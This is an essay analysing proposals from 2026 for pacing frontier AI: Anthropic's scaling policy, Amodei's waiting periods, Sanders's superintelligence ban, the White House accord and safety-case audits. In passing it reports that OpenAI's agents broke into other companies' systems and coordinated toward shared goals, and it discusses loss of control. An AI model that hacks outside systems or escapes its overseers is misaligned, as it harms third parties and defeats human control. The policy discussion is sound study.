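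Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place before reaching the next level.

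Anthropic imposed this conditional halt on itself. The condition for ending it was fairly concrete, because it is easier to check whether a company has installed a safeguard than whether a model is safe. But the company chose the levels and the measures, judged its own compliance and could rewrite the policy.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 dropped explicit references to pausing because the company reasoned that pausing alone achieves little while its rivals race ahead. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, submits some of its assessments to outside experts, and sets safety goals in a roadmap. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person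 who led the rewrite accepted that Anthropic had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic describes it as a voluntary framework. One roadmap goal was to build an internal method of bypassing the company's chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own comparison, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic had not made it a condition for training its next model.

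### The July letter

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei later gave the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down.

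That month, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

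The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them yet, so someone who thought the present speed was right could sign. The letter does not specify what level of capability should start a slowdown or what evidence would end it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

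Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. He also said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. That reason requires a different kind of evidence from a safety test. If the danger is that AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, for example, the main evidence would be how well the rest of the world has secured its software.

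### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei defined pacing as ensuring that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent that time on alignment. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

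The first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a message in which Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But the evaluators' job, as Amodei described it, is to verify and report. If they found a problem, the company or a government would still have to decide whether to stop.

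In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, so they would help decide what evidence was good enough. They would also need government help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

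The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. This would require evidence that each country was complying, which Amodei accepts is hard to verify. He would keep American export controls on China in the meantime.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outsiders could not easily have learned this, but the estimate covers only the speed of progress and does not show whether the models are safe.

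Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are backed by government penalties. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry's own funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

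### The five principles of November

Amodei (2026) partly met the first of these objections on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including that Congress make the evaluators compulsory. The proposal did not resolve the question of pay.

| Principle | What lets development go on | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally | The company |
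| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests do not reveal an "unacceptable risk to the public" | Government agencies or testers they license, with the government able to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's safety practices are adequate and work as described | Outside evaluators |
| Speed limit | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days passes | Nobody, though an agency could lengthen the wait |
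| Pacing the frontier | Safety and security have improved enough to match the model's capabilities | Presumably the government |

The second and fifth principles assign the burden of proof differently. The second lets the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, so a model that nobody understands would probably go ahead. Under the fifth, a model that reaches a capability threshold would stay blocked until the developer showed "corresponding improvements in safety and security". A law containing both would need to specify which applies when tests are inconclusive.

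Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science. He would still give the government the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He rejects the fifth principle as a way to set the pace, and prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research.

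Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not exempt a company from liability for harm because it had complied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. For most problems with today's systems, he also accepts the premise that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, but he does not accept it for superintelligence.

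### How a waiting period works

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Amodei points out that this is a matter of degree. He wants to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but he does not object to companies using AI to write routine code, as they have for years. Under his proposed law, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days.

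Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait applies to each new model that advances the frontier, though staff can still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

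A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose that each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the last one did (an invented figure). In a wait of w days, they do work that would have taken w/1.5 days with the new model, so the delay is

*w − w/1.5 = w/3*

or about five days for a 14-day wait and 25 days for a 75-day one. Over six generations of models, this adds up to about four weeks and five months.

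The AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives similar delays. Lifland reports that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

These figures are medians from wide ranges. The longer delays are for a waiting period that begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The shorter ones are for a developer that follows the 14-day rule throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Amodei's legal version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements and using each one immediately. Lifland still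 considers waiting periods promising and would make them longer. He also sees value in Anthropic practising them now.

A waiting period needs no safety standard, so it avoids the argument over what counts as proof. But a model could fail every test and still be allowed to work on its successor on day 91, unless another rule blocked it or the agency extended the wait. Compliance is also hard to check from outside. An engineer can ask a new model for help with training code in a few seconds, and the same research may improve both safety and capabilities. Regulators would probably have to rely on the embedded evaluators to catch violations.

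### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

This is a small conditional halt in the spirit of the 2023 policy. It stops one training run until the developer judges its safeguards good enough. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

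A second halt applies to the general release of new frontier models, but not to their use inside Anthropic. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the halt as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. According to Parekh, it will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose ground to its rivals by training its next model later, but its researchers can keep developing better methods in the meantime.

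In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered if Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle whether the pause was real by looking at what the company had planned before the announcement.

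EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose policies on the speed of research by mid-January, the month in which pretraining could begin.

### Whether one company should stop

Amodei rejects a pause because of AI's great benefits and his worry about authoritarian states. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. This reverses the default of the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause unless it had the required safeguards. Development would now continue if the evidence were unclear, when the 2023 policy would have stopped it.

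In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, the waits would delay it by 84 days. This assumes no progress during each wait, so by the formula above the real delay could be about a third of that. He also objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do.

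A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei with rough numbers. Suppose that rapid development has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic leads it, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make the outcome worse. But some people who want Anthropic to stop hope that its example would alarm the public and lead to a general halt. If q is the chance of that, and a general halt gives a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome (an invented figure), stopping alone is better only if

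*0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8*

or q is above about 57 per cent. If Anthropic's lead made no difference to safety, any chance of a general halt would be enough.

Mowshowitz questions how much difference the lead makes. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that its progress also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that his strategy would still work to some extent from second place, but he maintains that it works better from first.

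## What legislators and governments asked for, 2026

In 2026, politicians wrote conditions for AI development into bills, letters and declarations. Most concern institutions, such as a new law, a new agency or an outside audit, and few describe what evidence would show that an AI system is safe. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made the most far-reaching demands, proposing a moratorium on data centres in March and a ban on superintelligence in September.

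### Sanders's freeze on data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain other laws. One of these would require the federal government to review AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten "the future of humanity". The phrase "safe and effective" echoes drug law, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent of the drug label that defines its uses.

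Evidence of safety alone could not end the freeze. Congress would also have to act against job losses, share the wealth of AI companies with the public and set conditions for future data centres. For example, the data centres could not raise electricity bills or receive subsidies, and local communities could reject them. The freeze would end once Congress had passed the required laws and expressly lifted it, even if regulators had not approved any product. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are closer to bargaining terms than to a test.

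Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the power supply or cooling that AI chips need. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000 H100s and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven months. The largest existing sites are many times bigger. The freeze would slow the growth of computing power but would not stop frontier training.

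The bill would also ban exports of hardware for large-scale AI to countries that lack comparable laws. Read literally, "comparable" covers the rules on jobs and electricity bills too, so the ban might still apply to a country with very strict safety approval.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose companies had all said they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control. He urged them to "stand by your words" and warned that senators would act if they did not, according to Ya Libnan's *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

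On 3 September, *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) announced a bill to pause advanced AI immediately and ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders's main evidence was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. A press release from the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), again quoted the companies' promises, including Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February.

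Sanders unveiled the bill on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), and the account in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe four restrictions:

| Restriction | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
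| Ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Presumably the removal of the dangerous ability, under official supervision |
| Pause on advanced AI development | A new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Approval before public deployment | The agency's approval of that system |

The pause has a clear exit condition, but officials could meet it without learning anything about whether AI is safe. The agency could end the pause by writing weak rules, and Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency. Sanders and Casar leave the standard of evidence to the agency, which would take advice from a board of AI experts.

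Developers would bear the burden of proof at the approval stage. They would also have to submit plans before development, but Roll Call mentions final approval only for public deployment. If approval is required only then, a company could use an unapproved model internally unless the agency stopped it through its power to monitor frontier systems throughout their lives. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill set an easier condition, allowing developers to deploy advanced systems if they complied with a federal evaluation programme, which included handing over details of a model's training and design. Those who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

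The new bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence does. Its definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models already match many people at programming, translation and exam questions, so a court might find that they qualify. The agency would then have to supervise their destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, which suggests he did not intend this result.

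The precursor characteristics, which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify a system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, raise a similar problem. A model that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive, and no test could show that a capable language model has none. The agency would have to decide how much deception, and in what circumstances, makes a system illegal. That decision matters to developers because people who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

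### Support for the bill and objections to it

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, ControlAI's director, Miotti (2026), also called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A treaty like Barten's, by contrast, would restrict nothing until AI came close to the danger level.

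Sanders had quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how OpenAI's agents organised themselves and sacrificed some of their own for shared goals. But Patel disagreed with the proposed pause, asking "Pause to do what?" and arguing that it could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). The bill does direct officials to build a regulator and write rules. That work is useful, but it would reduce the danger from the next model only if the rules were good or safety researchers also made progress in the meantime. The sponsors' summary does not call for safety research.

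Other critics, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the government seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. A new department would probably need more than six months to hire staff and write rules. By then, on the estimate of MIRI's drafters, a Chinese company would have caught up. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry about China. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

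### Safety that has "demonstrably surpassed" the race

Five state legislators, the lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, made a different request on the day Sanders announced his bill. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed the breakneck pace" of their race for capability. It asked them to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties".

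To demonstrate this, somebody would have to measure safety and capability on scales that allow a comparison. Suppose that a laboratory's agents carry out a million tasks a day and that one task in 100,000 goes badly wrong (all figures here are invented). That makes ten serious failures a day. A year later, researchers have halved the failure rate, but the agents now carry out four million tasks a day:

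*4,000,000 × (1 / 200,000) = 20 failures per day*

The agents fail half as often per task but do four times as many tasks, so total failures have doubled. To prevent any increase in failures, researchers would have had to cut the failure rate per task to a quarter of its earlier level. If each failure by the more capable agents also did three times as much damage, researchers would have had to cut the rate to a twelfth to keep total damage from rising. A laboratory could therefore use the same year's records to claim success or failure, depending on the measure.

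The condition also compares how fast safety research and AI capability advance, but the danger depends on how far safety lags behind. Safety research could advance faster for several years and still be far behind if it started far behind. The legislators probably meant that safeguards should be good enough for the models that exist, but they did not say how good. Their stated aim, to "eliminate the risk" of a catastrophe, is stricter than any numerical threshold in the draft treaties.

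The laboratories would presumably choose the measures, since they would negotiate the framework. The third parties verifying the framework could confirm that each laboratory had kept to the agreed pace without judging whether safety had overtaken capability. For the condition to work as a test, the framework would have to fix the measures in advance and give someone outside the laboratories the final decision.

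Bores and colleagues turned to voluntary cooperation because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want this cooperation to replace legislation. Later in September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, Fortune reported. Official overseers might be better placed than the laboratories to choose the measures.

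### The United Nations and the demand for licences

Finland and Norway led a declaration on human control at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list of signatories, published on 21 September, has 22 names. They represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

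The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They did not specify who would make the tests mandatory or what result would block a release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Once convened, the states would still have to decide whether to stop anything.

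Such an institution would have little power over the leading American companies without their government's support. Trump rejected any international scheme the next day. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. A government that expects to win such a race has a strong reason to refuse any condition its companies might fail to meet.

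The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to go further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to introduce licences for AI developers. Developers would have to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and that people can control them. Countries would bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets. This puts the burden of proof on developers, and a country could impose these rules without waiting for a treaty.

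The first of the two guarantees would be harder to give, because no model exists to test before development. At that stage, Aguirre's demand is stricter than American reactor licensing, which requires only reasonable assurance before construction. Yet engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models. If regulators took "guarantee" literally, they would probably have to refuse every licence to develop a frontier model.

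Four days later, the institute's policy director endorsed a request by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Countries would press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". Researchers can finish that work without finding a solution, so somebody would have to decide whether the results were good enough. Brakel also wanted countries to invest in ways to verify how others use AI hardware, which any later deal between the United States and China would need.

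### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord concerns today's frontier models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He also wants Congress to adopt the term, which would make a law against superintelligence even harder to word.

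Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that the model does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
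4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

None of these layers, as Mascellino describes them, lets the auditor stop a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault the day before a launch can report it to the board committee, which is supposed to see that the company fixes it, but the company could launch the model first and fix it later. Only the company could call off the launch, and its directors answer to shareholders, who would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

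The auditor also checks something narrower than whether the model is safe. A company's monitoring could work as designed and still miss a danger that nobody had thought to monitor. At least in Mascellino's account, the accord also sets no maximum acceptable level of risk.

The second layer depends on executives listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor and a board committee would make such warnings harder to ignore, so the accord could still improve on what companies did before.

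The companies joined voluntarily, and the accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The Paris declaration and the next Congress

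On 9 November, some of the same companies made a broader promise by signing the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The initial signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The promise covers a model's whole life and includes independent evaluation. It goes further than the White House accord because public authorities would set the standard and oversee compliance. But companies have nothing to comply with where authorities have set no standard, so the promise will mean little for American companies at home until their government adopts or recognises one.

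The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public collection, which could include testing methods and risk assessments. Developers have reported near-zero results from different numbers and kinds of trials, which makes their safety evidence hard to compare. A standard format would make it easier to see which model did better on a test, but a regulator would still have to decide what score was good enough.

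Sanders kept pressing for his bill after the November midterm elections. In a Senate speech, he called AI a "national emergency" and accepted that experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). That is an argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but his bill would end the pause when regulators were ready, regardless of what developers had shown. He also noted that voters had approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Votes against local data centres are weak evidence of support for banning superintelligence, but they suggest that opposing the industry can win elections.

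The bill had been unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won the midterms, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could still veto it if both chambers passed it.

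## Whether safety evidence can decide when AI may advance, late 2026

The White House accord and the Paris declaration both call for independent evaluation, but neither lets an evaluator decide whether a company may advance. One popular plan for pacing AI would give outside auditors that power. A company could deploy a model only after convincing them that it would not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that such a plan would slow AI too late and let dangerous models through. The AI Futures Project published his essay on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's five principles.

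### The case for auditing each model

The AI Futures Project had itself praised a similar plan in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four ways to slow American companies: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a risk limit that outside assessors would enforce. Lifland and colleagues called the risk limit their best guess at the ideal, because the other three restrict only proxies for danger.

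A compute limit slows a company with excellent safeguards as much as a reckless one. A risk limit would let the safer company go ahead, which would reward safety work. Lifland and colleagues give the example of algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Companies would have a reason to adopt them together, since this would lower each company's risk level. Companies could also build stronger models whenever the safety evidence was good, which would give researchers more time to use those models on safety problems.

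Their sample rule was that companies must create less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed exactly at this limit for a year would create a risk of

*1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11*

or 11 per cent, more than 5,000 times the yearly limit that Barten suggested for a model. The figure was only an illustration, but assessors who cannot tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent could hardly enforce a much stricter rule.

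Compulsory audits might also replace improvised decisions, since auditors would at least ask every developer the same questions. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes how the US government used an export control order to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Nobody had systematically determined that Fable was riskier than other models.

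Writing a safety case may also improve the model. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, one respondent says that doing so led to a new idea for a safeguard, which is to use a varied group of AI models that are unlikely to share the same faults. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that people who set out to argue that a model is safe may think less clearly about whether it is.

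### Dangers outside the release decision

Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would still be a mistake to slow down only when the box gave a warning, because someone could steal a company's algorithms and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company had never built one itself. He considers the companies' current security too weak to stop a foreign government from doing this.

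Supporters could answer part of this objection by widening the audit to include security. Wasil and colleagues counted protection against theft as safety evidence, and Amodei's first principle also covers security. But a safety case covers what one company will do with one model, so it can't cover what a thief would do with a stolen copy.

Audits at release could also encourage companies to keep their strongest models in-house and avoid tests in which a model could misbehave, such as hacking exercises. Westover worries that people would then underestimate what AI can do. Requiring such tests and auditing internal use would help, though auditors would have far more to examine.

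Westover also thinks the plan would stop companies too late. Scher's driver could not see the cliff edge in the fog, but Westover argues that even a driver who can see it should brake early, because the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company trains a stronger model every three months and needs nine months to secure its systems against a foreign intelligence service. It would have to start this work three models before the first one that was too dangerous to let anyone steal. If it waited until auditors rejected that model, the model would sit on poorly protected computers for nine months.

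Auditors could build in a margin by rejecting models that are still well short of dangerous. Westover concedes that continuing for a while might improve security, since stronger models could help companies protect their systems before a pause. His stronger argument for starting early is diplomatic. Foreign governments have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas giving up progress now is convincing because it is a real sacrifice. A sudden pause might also leave too little time to negotiate. He thinks the United States has room to start because it leads China by several months, and that this lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

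### Weak arguments and the pressure to approve them

Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. According to *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety*, companies have less than a 20 per cent chance of producing strong safety cases if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, and no company is likely to hold back on its own because it lacks a strong safety case.

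If auditors were strict, the plan would then amount to a halt, which many campaigners would welcome. Westover considers an overlong pause one of the plan's lesser risks, but he expects auditors to be lenient. Without an agreed method, they would have to rely on their own judgement, and companies would press them to approve. They might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Dangerous development would continue, "but now with a stamp of approval".

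Companies could also keep applying until they succeeded. Suppose auditors have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a safety case for an unsafe model, and the company submits six versions. If the auditors judge each version afresh, the chance that they accept at least one is

*1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 0.74*

Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring new evidence with each application, so that a better-written argument would not be enough.

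*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* recommends requiring audits only of the companies that spend the most, so that the cost of complying does not shut out smaller competitors. It also recommends comparing each auditor's findings with those of rival auditors, government institutes and outsiders who earn bounties for finding faults. This would expose an auditor who missed what others had found, but it would not reveal a danger that everyone had missed.

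Auditors also need access that a company cannot withdraw. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August proposals pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic, the only demonstrated case of employee-level access, was voluntary. Anthropic could narrow it as soon as an audit threatened its training plans. Another reader noted that bank examiners have a legal right to enter, and Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries.

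### How well experts and AI models judge safety research

Little direct evidence exists on how well anyone can judge safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts.

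To make the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers comparing two proposals preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for revised judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised estimated agreement to 77 per cent.

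The researchers were judging ideas for future work, whereas an auditor has to judge whether finished evidence supports a claim. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Because the labels record opinions, nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

Even so, the 53 per cent figure should worry anyone who plans to rely on auditors. Baig and colleagues reached 77 per cent by removing the close calls, which auditors cannot do. If three independent auditors each had a 77 per cent chance of being right, their majority vote would be right about 87 per cent of the time. If each had a 53 per cent chance, the vote would be right only about 54 per cent of the time.

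The results are more informative about whether AI could take over this kind of judgement. Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly did. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Part of the weakness may be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models improved by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

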